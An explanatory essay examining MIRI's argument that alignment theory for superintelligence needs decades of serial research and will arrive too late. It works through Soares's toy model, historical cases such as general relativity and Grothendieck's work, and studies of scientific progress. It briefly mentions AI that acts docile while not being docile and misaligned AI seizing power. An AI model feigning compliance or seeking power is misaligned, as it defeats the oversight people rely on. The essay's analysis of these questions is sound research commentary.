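# Can foundational alignment theory arrive before advanced AI? The argument from serial research time

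## What is the claim that alignment theory will come too late?

Alignment is the work of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for more than two decades, thinks researchers will not finish in time. It argues, roughly, that aligning a system far more capable than any human would require a theory of how such systems reason and hold goals, which researchers do not have. MIRI thinks this theory would take decades to develop because each advance depends on the one before it, so adding researchers would not speed up the work much. It thinks AI companies will build the dangerous systems before the theory is ready.

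Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, although forecasters set the threshold differently. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. The argument is about superintelligence, but MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction for general readers, predicts that superintelligence will follow quickly once AI reaches human-level generality. Forecasts of AGI therefore help in estimating how much time remains.

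The word "alignment" is less settled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common definition, that an AI's goals, values and behaviour should all match what its creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists still largely don't understand what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice current research deals only with behaviour. MIRI uses a more demanding definition, on which the alignment of superintelligence means the technical problems of "robustly directing superintelligent AIs at intended objectives", and it warns that an AI can act docile when convenient without being docile. Much of the disagreement over whether alignment needs a new theory starts from this difference.

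### MIRI and agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to believe that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, according to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities interested in clearer reasoning and in existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. Agent foundations became its main subject in 2013. In 2017 it moved its main effort to a set of engineering-heavy research directions. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, judged in December 2020 that these had "largely failed". Since 2023 MIRI has put policy and public communication ahead of research.

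Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what reasoning, goals and decisions are for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the idea in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Existing theories of rational choice fit him well. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can improve or damage herself. Her own decision is also part of the world she is trying to predict.

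Any real AI system is in Emmy's position, and nobody has a theory of agents like Emmy to match the theory of agents like Alexei. This matters for alignment because an agent that improves itself, or builds a smarter successor, needs some way to be sure that the original goals survive the change.

One example of the field's problems is how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not had time to prove. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) consider a computer that runs a known program. If the output depends on a coin toss, nobody can work it out without looking at the coin, but if it depends on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd or even, anyone with time to do the arithmetic can work it out by thought alone.

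Probability theory handles the coin but breaks down on the digit. One of its rules is that if statement A implies statement B, then B is at least as probable as A:

Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A ⇒ B.

Let B be the statement that the 87,653rd digit is a 7, and suppose B is true. In formal logic, any statement implies every true statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies B. Under the rule, an ideal reasoner must then be as sure of B as of "1 + 1 = 2" before doing any calculation. A reasoner with limited time should give B a probability of about 10%, since there are ten possible digits and no known shortcut for guessing the right one.

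Garrabrant and colleagues' solution treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence corresponds to a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents expresses 50% confidence. A reasoner passes the test if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits against its prices while risking only a limited sum. They proved that a computable procedure can pass, and that any procedure that passes learns to give about 10% to claims like the one about a distant digit. They called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The procedure uses computing resources inefficiently, does not choose what to think about, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run.

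Three years later, Demski and Garrabrant still listed this problem, which they call logical uncertainty, as open. They also listed the problem of combining an existing decision theory with an account of logical uncertainty. Researchers can start combining them early, but they can hardly finish before someone has supplied that account. The claim that alignment theory will come too late rests on dependencies like this one.

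### Serial and parallelizable work

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on when to work against existential risks, the philosopher Toby Ord illustrated such dependence with a skyscraper. Builders cannot put up the structure of one storey until the one below it stands. If each storey takes a week, fifty storeys take fifty weeks, and a thousand extra builders would not allow anyone to start on the top floor on the first day. Painting the rooms can be divided among workers, so a hundred painters could finish in one day the hundred rooms that would take one painter a hundred days.

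Painting is parallelizable work, which many people or machines can share at once, while raising the storeys is serial work. The serial depth of a job is the length of its longest chain of steps that must be done one after another, and serial time is the calendar time the job needs because each step must wait for the one before. Serial depth limits how much extra labour can speed up a job, but it doesn't fix the duration exactly, since a bigger crew might still finish each storey in five days instead of seven.

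Research usually involves both parallel and serial work. Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, says in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that more researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do these at the same time and recombine the results. If two teams independently write the same paper, the second paper adds nothing new. Nate Soares bases an argument about alignment on this distinction in *A note about differential technological development* (2022), which includes a simple numerical model. He thinks that many people can observe the behaviour of present-day AI systems in parallel, but that work requiring the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial.

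Ord was more cautious. He was less certain about serial depth than about any other consideration in his essay, and the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. He also saw a disadvantage in starting early, since research done long before a danger is near may address the wrong problem.

### The argument in four premises

MIRI and its researchers have made their case in several places and with varying emphasis. Its parts fit together like this:

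1. Safe superintelligence needs a theory that we lack.
2. That theory has a long serial depth.
3. Neither more people nor machines can shorten the sequence enough.
4. Advanced AI will arrive sooner.

MIRI's *The Problem* contains something close to each premise. MIRI considers the field "nowhere near" having a theory that relates how an AI behaves in training to how it behaves once it has a real chance to seize power. It says the technical work could easily take "multiple generations of researchers". It also says a well-funded crash program would fail, and it calls plans to use unaligned AIs to align superintelligence "unsound". MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

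MIRI's stated objection to the crash program, however, is that too few experts can tell a sound proposal from a lethal one, and that whoever assembled the team would need the same skill to pick those experts out from a crowd with strong incentives to oversell. This has little to do with serial depth. Soares objects that the thinking itself cannot be divided among researchers. Both objections support the same premise, but a larger supply of good judges would remove only MIRI's.

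MIRI published its conclusion in January 2024, in a strategy update that called it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. This judgement covers the whole field, not only agent foundations. It leaves room for hope, and MIRI's staff differed in how much they had. By December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

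The four premises establish only that the theory arrives late, not that humanity goes extinct. Someone who accepts all four could still doubt that a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists this among the questions they leave open, along with how hard alignment is and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

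The premises about serial depth, shortening and arrival come down to a comparison of durations. Let D be the number of years the chain of steps would take at the present pace, k the factor by which people or machines could speed it up, and T the number of years until superintelligence. The theory comes too late if

D / k > T.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the theory requires a 40-year chain of research, research speeds up by a factor of 2, and advanced AI arrives in 10 years. The theory then takes 20 years and is 10 years late. It would arrive in time if the chain were only 15 years long, if the speed-up were a factor of 5, or if AI arrived in 25 years. What counts as "long" or "enough" in the premises therefore depends on the other quantities. The premise that safety needs the theory is separate from this comparison, and lateness matters only if that premise is true.

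Someone who denies that premise thinks a lesser kind of knowledge will be enough. One reader who replied to Soares's note suggested that a non-rigorous "craft" of alignment might be good enough for systems within a certain range of ability, in which case a late theory would be disappointing but not catastrophic. MIRI answers that a craft develops by trial and error, and that developers may not survive a failed trial with a superintelligence. MIRI does not demand a proof of safety, though. Another reply to the note points out that no one could prove by deduction that a system is aligned, and that the theorems are meant to help people understand how alignment works. The same discussion includes Yudkowsky's statement that he would accept an AGI that performed some pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

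The theory might also be difficult without requiring many steps that have to happen in sequence. A commenter on the strategy update thought that researchers could solve the technical problem, or clear up much of the confusion around it, within ten years. The commenter guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach, many of them starting from similar assumptions. When few people have attempted a problem, there is little evidence of how many steps its solution needs. Anyone who takes this view would want more researchers with different starting points, and would see MIRI's turn away from research as premature.

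One can deny the premise about shortening by accepting that the chain is long but arguing that someone or something can get through it faster. The reader who proposed a craft of alignment also imagined a sequence of AI systems in which each one, aligned well enough for its own level of ability, helps researchers align the next. That plan requires helpers that are already aligned, so the dispute with MIRI is first about whether such helpers will exist. Soares and Yudkowsky would look to people with enhanced cognitive abilities, according to the strategy update. Enhancement also takes time, and one supporter of the idea thought highly enhanced adults were possible in 30 years.

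MIRI could also be wrong about when advanced AI will arrive. AI progress could be slower than MIRI expects, or governments could hold it back. MIRI is working toward the second outcome. Since 2023, its first objective has been an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until scientific understanding has changed drastically. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes this halt as "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward".

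## Why would alignment theory need decades of sequential work?

The claim that alignment work is unusually sequential goes back at least to June 2013, when Eliezer Yudkowsky made it in a post titled *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* FAI stands for friendly AI, his term for what researchers now call aligned AI. Yudkowsky (2013) thought economic growth would be good for humanity's long-term future in a world of steady technological progress. But he expected that future to depend on whether friendly or unfriendly AI came first, and he suspected that growth favored unfriendly AI.

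Yudkowsky's reasoning began with an AI that rewrites itself, since nobody had a theory of how to make its original goals survive the changes. He thought the most likely cause of failure was the total serial depth of the research needed to develop such a theory and put it into practice. Researchers might also fail to give the AI the right goals to begin with. He expected this work to be "mathier and more insight-based" than the development of unfriendly AI, where people could more easily combine many pieces and make up for missing insight with computing power. A richer world has more researchers and computers at work in any given year, which would help unfriendly AI development more. He said he would prefer worlds in which the default path to unfriendly AI ended in 2055 instead of 2035.

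He wasn't suggesting that anyone sabotage the economy, and he thought any one person's influence on it would be tiny. He later offered a cleaner version of the question. Suppose the world had reached its 2013 level of development in 2003, so that people had the same technology but ten fewer years to think. Would friendly AI be in a better or a worse position?

### What the odds of 2:1 to 4:1 cover

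Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the same discussion that the argument depended on five claims. He could not see how anyone would give any of them a probability above 50%, and he put the chance that all five were true below 1%. Yudkowsky merged two of the claims and replied with his own odds.

| Christiano's claim | Yudkowsky's odds |
|---|---|
| Future welfare depends above all on whether AI is friendly | 5:1 to 10:1 |
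| This will happen quite soon, and the relevant AI work has begun | None, because he thought it irrelevant |
| Friendliness depends mainly on having a theory of goal stability, and the main difficulty of that theory, compared with building unfriendly AI, is its serial depth | 2:1 to 4:1, for a merged and reworded claim |
| A 1% boost to this year's economy has a noticeable effect on how parallel AI work is | 10:1 or better |

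Yudkowsky gave odds of 2:1 to 4:1, or a probability of about 67% to 80%, that friendly AI involves insight-heavy problems that divide less well than the work that might produce unfriendly AI. He called this the main weak point of his case, although he thought the opposite claim was weaker still. The odds do not cover how long the theory would take, since a problem can divide worse than AI development does and still take only three years. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the duration, but wrote that even 80 years would not make him relax about serial depth, because he saw no obvious threshold beyond which there would be enough time.

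The product of his lowest figures is about 50%, far above Christiano's 1%. Yudkowsky distrusted the multiplication itself, arguing that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. Someone could have made the Moon landing look impossible this way, he said. Christiano didn't think this was a fallacy, because in his view Yudkowsky had described one specific causal pathway, and specific pathways usually are improbable.

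Other replies show that the argument about growth can establish little about seriality. Katja Grace, in *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, accepted that friendly AI was the more serial problem but drew the opposite conclusion, that growth would favour serial work. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would have done in parallel, and no newcomer has to learn the subject from scratch. Her reply depends on growth speeding up thinking along with everything else. Her examples, robotic cars and more efficient coffee lids, free up hours in the day, but it is less clear that a difficult idea comes sooner to someone with more free hours. Grace didn't think it obvious that thinking would speed up less than other work.

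Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, agreed with Yudkowsky about growth, but for a different reason. Suppose unfriendly AI requires 1,000 units of work and receives 10 a year, while friendly AI requires 2,000 units and receives 1 a year. With no economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. In either case, friendly AI has received only 100 of its 2,000 units by then, but growth has removed 65 years in which somebody might have changed the proportions. This would be true even if the work on friendly AI could be divided perfectly among researchers, so a person can want more time without believing that alignment is serial.

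The comparison also depends on how serial AI development is. One commenter thought computer chip research was more likely than friendly AI research to have hit a serial limit, because chip research had plenty of money and had probably exhausted the gains from working in parallel, while hardly anyone was funding friendly AI research.

### Soares's model of 1,000 person-years

Nine years later, Nate Soares expressed the comparison as a number of years. His 2022 note is about differential technological development, the idea that humanity should hold back dangerous technologies and accelerate those that improve safety (Nielsen, 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). Nielsen traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The introductory article *Differential technological development* quotes a later wording in which Bostrom singles out technologies that raise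 or lower existential risk.

Some AI researchers apply a version of this idea to their own work. They admit that their research advances capabilities (what AI systems can do) but say that it advances alignment more and is therefore good on balance. Soares thinks most such research does more harm than good. He objects that these researchers add up alignment progress as if it were all alike.

Soares gives an example in which aligning an AGI requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year chunks that different people can work on at the same time. The other 100 form four chunks of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of these faster, so the project takes at least 25 years however many people work on it. Soares treats 26 years as enough, which implies that the four long chunks can run in parallel.

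It takes forty people to reach that minimum. Four of them spend 25 years on one serial chunk each. The other 36 complete five of the short chunks each, which accounts for all 180. With fewer people the total amount of work sets the pace, so twenty would need 50 years and ten would need 100. With N researchers, and ignoring the rounding to whole chunks, the time in years is the larger of two numbers:

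max(25, 1,000 / N).

Adding a forty-first researcher would not shorten the project. With 184 researchers, 180 of them could finish the entire divisible part in five years, but they would then wait two decades for the other four to finish the part that can't be divided.

Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, so the work finishes with a year to spare. If someone's capabilities research brings AGI forward by two years, the four serial chunks will each be a year short when it arrives. Soares calls this a "death sentence", even if the same research also completed all 900 person-years of the divisible work. In that case, the field would still fail with 996 of the 1,000 person-years done.

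That figure shows how much Soares's model relies on a sharp threshold. In the model, 24 years of work on a 25-year chunk is worth nothing. Real researchers that close to finishing would probably know a good deal, and some of it might make an AI system safer. Soares says he sees the field as more complicated than his toy model. But the conclusion about the two lost years still depends on something like the threshold, and someone who thinks partial theories bring partial safety would expect a smaller loss.

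The model also supports his conclusion only if enough people are doing the divisible work. With twenty researchers, the shortage of labour delays the job, and an extra hundred person-years of divisible work would let it finish sooner. Soares expects a lot of waste. As a more realistic way to get the 900 person-years done, he imagines 1,800 people working for ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. At that rate, the divisible part would need 720 people instead of 36. He doesn't apply the same discount to the serial part, where it would matter more. If the person working on a 25-year chunk did the job correctly only half the time, the chunk would take 50 years, and hiring more people would not shorten it.

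### Why theory might resist division

Soares expects alignment theory to need long stretches of sequential work partly because researchers in a theoretical field cannot use a concept before somebody has formed it. He also doubts that a committee could have produced Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry. He thinks achievements like these need some researcher to "retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years" and rebuild the concepts involved, because one person has to hold enough of the pieces in mind to see how they fit together.

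A longer delay comes from waiting for a new generation of researchers. Soares reads the history of mathematics and physics as showing that fields often develop around slightly wrong ideas. Those ideas still help, because learning them gives students enough technical skill to see what is confused. The students are also young enough to try an entirely different approach, which then replaces the old one. Soares cites the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. He argues that if alignment needs three such replacements, five years will not be enough, however important the field has become by then.

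A few years in a mountain lair would account for only a small part of 25 years, so most of the time must come from generational turnover. Soares says even 25 years seems "pretty fast" to him for this kind of change. Three replacements in 25 years would take about eight years each. If each took 25 years, the total would be 75 years.

Soares contrasts this with the study of an AI that already exists, which he calls "AI psychologizing". If developers had built a mind that people could understand, and had good tools for looking inside it, a very large number of people could each examine a different part of its thinking. Most of the human labour spent on alignment might go into this work, and nearly all of it could be done in parallel. Soares doubts this will happen in practice, since it would require both comprehensible AI and much better tools. He places most current alignment research somewhere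 between AI psychologizing and pure theory.

One reader of the note pointed out that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained AI system, has serial parts too. Somebody has to work out how to interpret a new type of system before others can apply the method widely, and the field still has to decide how to state its questions precisely. So a research area may contain a short serial part and a lot of work that can be divided among many people. Soares's model allows for this, but it means that we can't tell how serial a project is from whether its researchers run experiments or prove theorems.

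### The case against trading time for progress

Soares tests his view against an imaginary opponent, a capabilities researcher with unusually good intentions. She says that alignment is hard partly because there is no artificial mind to study, and that building more capable systems now brings such a mind closer. She is willing to stop when it becomes dangerous.

Soares doubts that there will be much time left after the first rudimentary AGI, and expects a handful of years at best. Several groups tend to make the same discovery at around the same time. AI researchers publish their important insights, and will probably keep doing so until it is too late. Security against theft is poor, and excited people will persuade themselves that it is fine to continue.

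His opponent then argues that those few years could contain an enormous amount of research. The best scientists would want to work on alignment once a misaligned mind was in front of them, the danger would be obvious, and there would be a lot of money in solving alignment. Soares doubts that people would behave so sensibly. But he argues that even if they did, there would still be a shortage of calendar years, which extra researchers can't fix. Five thousand people working for five years make 25,000 person-years, 25 times what his model requires, but none of them would have finished a 25-year chunk of work.

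If the serial part is that long, this is a good answer. It is weaker on how much the capabilities research speeds up AGI. Another reader asked whether Soares would apply the same kind of model to building AGI. If AGI also has a serial part, a researcher brings AGI forward only by advancing that part. Someone who joins the many people already doing the divisible part of capabilities work may not bring AGI any closer. The reader guessed that Soares would say little serial work remains before AGI because current methods may be enough without fundamentally new insights. In that case, extra labour does hasten AGI. The objection to trading time therefore depends on Yudkowsky's 2013 comparison of the two kinds of work as much as on the length of the serial chunks.

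Soares makes an exception for some agent foundations research. He feels much more positive about it, even though it might also advance capabilities, because he thinks it offers serial progress. If it succeeded well enough to make AI more capable, it would probably also have taught people a lot about alignment. Its researchers are not trying to break performance records, and mainstream AI researchers are less likely to rush to use results from a field they do not follow. He warns that if unusual research shortens AI timelines at all, it is more likely to shorten them by a lot, and he advises caution about publishing. He also does not want everyone to move into agent foundations, because he is "far too pessimistic about" it to make it humanity's only hope.

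### What if the number is 5, or 50?

Soares chose the 25 years to illustrate a point, not by listing unsolved problems or measuring how long past theories took. Other estimates are rough and concern different kinds of work. Toby Ord's essay for the Global Priorities Project found delays of a couple of years at most in business. Epoch AI judges that a lack of research inputs has historically slowed technological development more than difficulty in dividing the work has. This is some evidence that long chains of sequential work are not the norm, but a theory of minds may be an exception.

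We can see how much depends on the number by changing it and keeping the rest of the model the same. The model still has four serial chunks, with one person on each, and 900 person-years of divisible work. The last two columns assume that enough people are available.

| Length of each serial chunk | Shortest possible time | People needed to achieve it | If AGI is 26 years away | If AGI is 24 years away |
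|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | 184 | In time | In time |
| 25 years | 25 years | 40 | In time | One year late |
| 50 years | 50 years | 22 | 24 years late | 26 years late |

If the work comes in five-year chunks, more researchers can make up for having less time. The job needs 37 people if AGI is 26 years away, since each can complete five chunks before then. If AGI is 24 years away, each can complete only four, and the job needs 46. Nine more researchers make up for the two lost years, so the opponent in Soares's dialogue would be right that a project could be worth it if it brought AGI forward slightly but attracted dozens of people to alignment.

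If the chunks of sequential work take 50 years, the theory will arrive far too late whether or not the two years are lost, and a modest delay to AI would not change that. Anyone who believed the 50-year figure would have to look for a very long halt, a way to shorten the sequence of work, or an approach to safety that does not need the theory.

The two years change the outcome only if the serial part takes more than 24 years but no more than 26. Soares's example is vivid because his figures fall in that range. Nobody knows how long the serial part will take, so the harm from losing a year depends on how likely the work is to finish in that particular year.

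The number of years needed also affects when to start. Ord worried that early research might address the wrong problem, and thought that specific research done decades ahead might have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. That is a good reason to wait until the danger is clearer if the chain takes five years. But if it takes 25 or 50, waiting uses up time that later effort can't replace, so researchers have to start early and accept the risk of working on the wrong problem.

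### Is the theory that alignment needs a serial one?

Soares's examples make it plausible that some theories took a long time because their steps had to come in order. Whether alignment depends on such a theory is a separate question. One reader noticed that his examples all came from mathematics or theoretical work, which may be almost the only human activity that is so serial. Engineering is much easier to divide among people, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. Another reader replied that the examples were theoretical for a reason. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence even in principle, so alignment is not yet an engineering problem. Once someone supplies a framework, a huge number of engineers could work on alignment in parallel.

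This answer is reasonable if a framework has to come first. But that assumes safety requires a theory we lack, and the fact that theoretical work is sequential can't show that this is true.

The theory in question has also changed. In 2013 Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with how an AI could keep its goals while rewriting itself. Wei Dai suggested that people might never need to solve that problem, because with a general enough way to transfer values, the first friendly AI could design a completely new successor and give it the same values. Dai thought transferring values was the harder problem, because it was more philosophical and the world has many more technically gifted people to recruit than philosophically gifted ones. That would make the bottleneck a shortage of philosophical talent rather than a long chain of steps. By 2022 Soares was describing a broader theory, an understanding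 of minds and optimization that would let people reliably aim an AGI at a chosen task. Yudkowsky and Soares both inferred that the work was serial from its mathematical and conceptual character, without setting out the steps and showing which depended on which.

One can count the storeys of a skyscraper, but not the steps in agent foundations, because some of them require concepts nobody has thought of yet. A few dependencies are visible, such as the one between logical uncertainty and decision theory. They show that some of the work has to happen in order, but not how many steps there are or how long each will take. The missing concepts could make the chain longer than Soares supposed or reveal a way around most of it.

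This also makes his advice to protect serial work hard to follow. One reader argued that the advice matters less if nobody can reliably tell which research is on the critical path, and that parallel research may reveal it. In a thread on the same forum, *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, the poster accepted Soares's description of the bottleneck and asked for ways around it. The poster put "inherently" in quotation marks because they thought some of the seriality might come from how researchers work rather than from the subject.

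A bigger problem for Soares's argument is that some steps in the chain may require studying capable AI systems. The reader who raised interpretability gave an example from image recognition. People could not make sense of the patterns that small, shallow networks learned from pictures of handwritten digits, but they could mostly make sense of those that deeper networks learned from a large collection of photographs. Another critic thought that much conceptual alignment work was confused and would benefit from real systems that showed traits such as agency and planning. If they are right, slowing AI would also slow some alignment research. Slowing AI might still be worthwhile, because it would give the purely conceptual steps more time. But a researcher with only the small networks could have studied them for many more years without learning what the deeper ones revealed.

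## What does the history of science show about hurrying new theory?

The theories Soares cites, general relativity and Grothendieck's algebraic geometry, took years to develop, but a theory can be slow for several reasons. Researchers may need an earlier result that nobody has produced yet. Or the earlier results may all exist, but nobody works on the problem, or everyone who does makes the same mistake. Only the wait for an earlier result counts as serial depth. More people, or different people, might have shortened the other delays.

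### General relativity and algebraic geometry, step by step

Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, describes space and time for observers in steady motion and leaves out gravity. General relativity, which he completed in November 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. The steps between them are unusually well documented.

| Period | What Einstein did | Why the theory was not finished |
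|---|---|---|
| 1905 to late 1907 | Published special relativity, then realised that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight | The new theory had to build on special relativity |
| 1908 to mid-1911 | Published nothing on gravity and worked mostly on quantum problems | He was busy with something else |
| Mid-1911 to mid-1912 | Returned to gravity and came to think he needed curved space and time | He was still forming the concepts |
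| Mid-1912 to mid-1913 | Studied the geometry of curved spaces with his friend Marcel Grossmann | The mathematics existed, but he had to learn it |
| Mid-1913 to November 1915 | Defended a set of wrong equations, then replaced them | He had made a mistake |

Bernhard Riemann had laid the foundations of that geometry in 1854, and by about 1900 Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the methods Einstein needed, so he wasn't waiting for mathematicians. His notebook from 1912–13 contains equations very close to the final ones, but he rejected them because he thought they disagreed with Newton's theory in ordinary conditions.

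Einstein spent about six of the eight years after 1907 on other subjects and on the wrong equations, which leaves about two. Two years is probably too low an estimate for the serial part, because he learned things from the wrong equations that helped him find the right ones. Still, a second person might have saved some time. The mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory in the summer of 1915, and by November Hilbert was presenting a closely related theory of his own. He could be that quick only because Einstein had already worked out what the problem was.

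Alexander Grothendieck's work is a better example of a long chain. Algebraic geometry studies shapes defined by polynomial equations. In 1949 André Weil made conjectures about how many solutions such equations have in finite number systems. He suggested that a proof could come from cohomology, a tool for studying the overall form of a shape, but no existing version worked for these equations. In 1955 Jean-Pierre Serre brought sheaves into the subject, which Jean Leray had invented in the 1940s to track how local information fits together. From the late 1950s Grothendieck built on this to rewrite the foundations of algebraic geometry, and in the early 1960s he and his collaborators constructed the missing kind of cohomology. Pierre Deligne, who had studied with Grothendieck, proved the last of Weil's conjectures in 1973.

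That took 24 years, almost exactly the length of the serial chunks in Soares's model, and most of the steps depended on earlier ones. It also supports his point about generations. Deligne was four when Weil published the conjectures. He learned Grothendieck's machinery as a student and then used it in a way Grothendieck had not planned. But a group of people shared the work within each step. During the main part of it, Grothendieck ran a seminar near Paris where students and colleagues developed parts of the theory, and Jean Dieudonné helped him write up the foundations.

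Soares picked famous, difficult theories, but someone who wanted to show that theory can be quick could pick others. Alan Turing learned of a problem about the limits of mechanical proof from lectures in Cambridge in 1935. By May 1936 he had submitted a solution that contained the modern definition of computation, and Alonzo Church had reached the same conclusion independently in the United States. Turing relied on Kurt Gödel's results of 1931, so his work was also part of a chain, though a short one. Examples chosen after the fact can show that some theories develop slowly and others quickly, but not which kind is more common or which kind alignment needs.

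Nobody was hurrying these people, either. Einstein could put gravity aside for more than three years because the delay would do no great harm. The most famous scientific project with a deadline, the wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, led to a test explosion in July 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of fission in December 1938. But the physicists had most of the theory they needed when they began, so their speed is better evidence about engineering than about forming new concepts.

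### Was special relativity late or quick?

A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update draws the opposite lesson from the same period of physics. The commenter argues that physicists in the late 1800s were so committed to absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never gave up their traditional notions of space and time. Einstein gave up those notions and published the theory in the same year as his work on light quanta. On this account, a field can look hopeless only because its members started from the wrong concepts, and it can recover suddenly.

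The dates partly support this. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect any motion through the ether in 1887, and Lorentz had most of the necessary equations by 1904. It is hard to name a result that physicists were still waiting for in 1905. How long special relativity took Einstein depends on the starting point. He later recalled that he finished the paper about five weeks after the decisive idea came to him, but that he had first puzzled over the problem at sixteen, about ten years earlier.

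The commenter's other examples, Newton and Darwin, only looked quick from the outside. Newton had some of his ideas about gravity in the mid-1660s but published the full theory in 1687, after Edmond Halley visited him in 1684 and asked about planetary orbits. Darwin thought of natural selection in 1838 and published it in 1858, alongside Alfred Russel Wallace's independent version. Much of each delay came from their turning to other work or holding back what they had. But the commenter's claim was mostly about how progress looks to other people, who may see somebody doing "some weird thing over there" until the finished work appears. If that is right, the lack of visible progress in alignment theory is weak evidence about how far off a solution is, and nobody would get much warning that one was near.

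Soares and the commenter both think that fields get stuck on bad concepts. Soares expects to wait for a new generation, while the commenter would look now for people who never shared the old framework, and wants more of them working in more "ontologically decorrelated" ways, meaning from different basic assumptions. Einstein in 1905 could be an example for either of them, since he was 26, knew the physics well, and worked in a patent office.

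### Do fields wait for their leaders to die?

Planck's remark about opponents dying concerns how scientists accept a theory, while Soares needs a claim about how they discover one. Quantum physics, another of Soares's examples, shows the difference. Planck introduced the quantum in 1900, and Werner Heisenberg published the first version of modern quantum mechanics in 1925, when he was 23. That 25-year gap fits Soares's account of discovery. But Erwin Schrödinger was 38 when he published his own version the following year, and physicists accepted the new mechanics within a few years, without the older generation having to die first. Planck and Einstein were both still alive.

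Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested the remark more systematically in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They note that earlier studies gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories, so they looked at ordinary progress in the life sciences instead. They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. Using an algorithm that groups papers by topic, they found 3,076 narrow subfields in which these people had worked. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent researchers had not died, and measured how the number of papers changed after each death.

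Papers by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5%, although that estimate is imprecise. The growth was concentrated in important work. The number of papers by non-collaborators among the 1% most cited of their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom half hardly changed. The new authors mostly came from outside the subfield and tended not to cite the star's work.

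Azoulay and colleagues don't think the stars had been blocking outsiders directly. Only three of the 452 sat on a grant review panel for the US National Institutes of Health in the five years before they died, and another three were journal editors. It seems more likely that outsiders did not want to challenge such a prominent scientist. The increase was larger in subfields whose star had more citations. It was also larger where research was less tightly focused on shared topics, though that difference could have been due to chance.

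This gives Soares some support, since a leading scientist's presence can apparently keep new approaches out. But it does not support a wait of 25 years, because the newcomers were not necessarily young. They were researchers from outside the subfield who started publishing there within a few years of the scientist's death. A small field that worried about its own assumptions could try to attract such people while its leading scientists are still alive. The effect was also modest, and Azoulay and colleagues found that the newcomers refreshed their subfields without overturning them. They warn against applying the results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, and agent foundations is closer to pure mathematics, which they mention as a contrast with its very small teams.

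### Can a field have too many people?

If alignment became urgent and well funded, thousands of researchers might join the field, which could make it harder for new ideas to gain attention. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, along with 1.8 billion citations. In subjects that published more papers a year, the most-cited papers were harder to displace. The correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was about 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

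They suggest two causes. Overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so authors stay close to those papers. When many new ideas arrive together, they also compete for attention, and none builds up a following. In a subject with 1,000 papers a year, a paper that eventually joined the 0.1% most cited typically took nine years to get there. In the largest subjects it took less than a year, which suggests that papers that didn't become famous quickly never did.

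Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. In their supplement, they discuss the possibility that a young field explores in many directions until it finds a productive set of ideas, which then make the field grow. In that case, settled opinion would lead to a larger field instead of the reverse. A stable list of most-cited papers also doesn't have to mean stagnation. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, which describes a method for measuring protein, has held first place every year since 1982, and the field has kept advancing.

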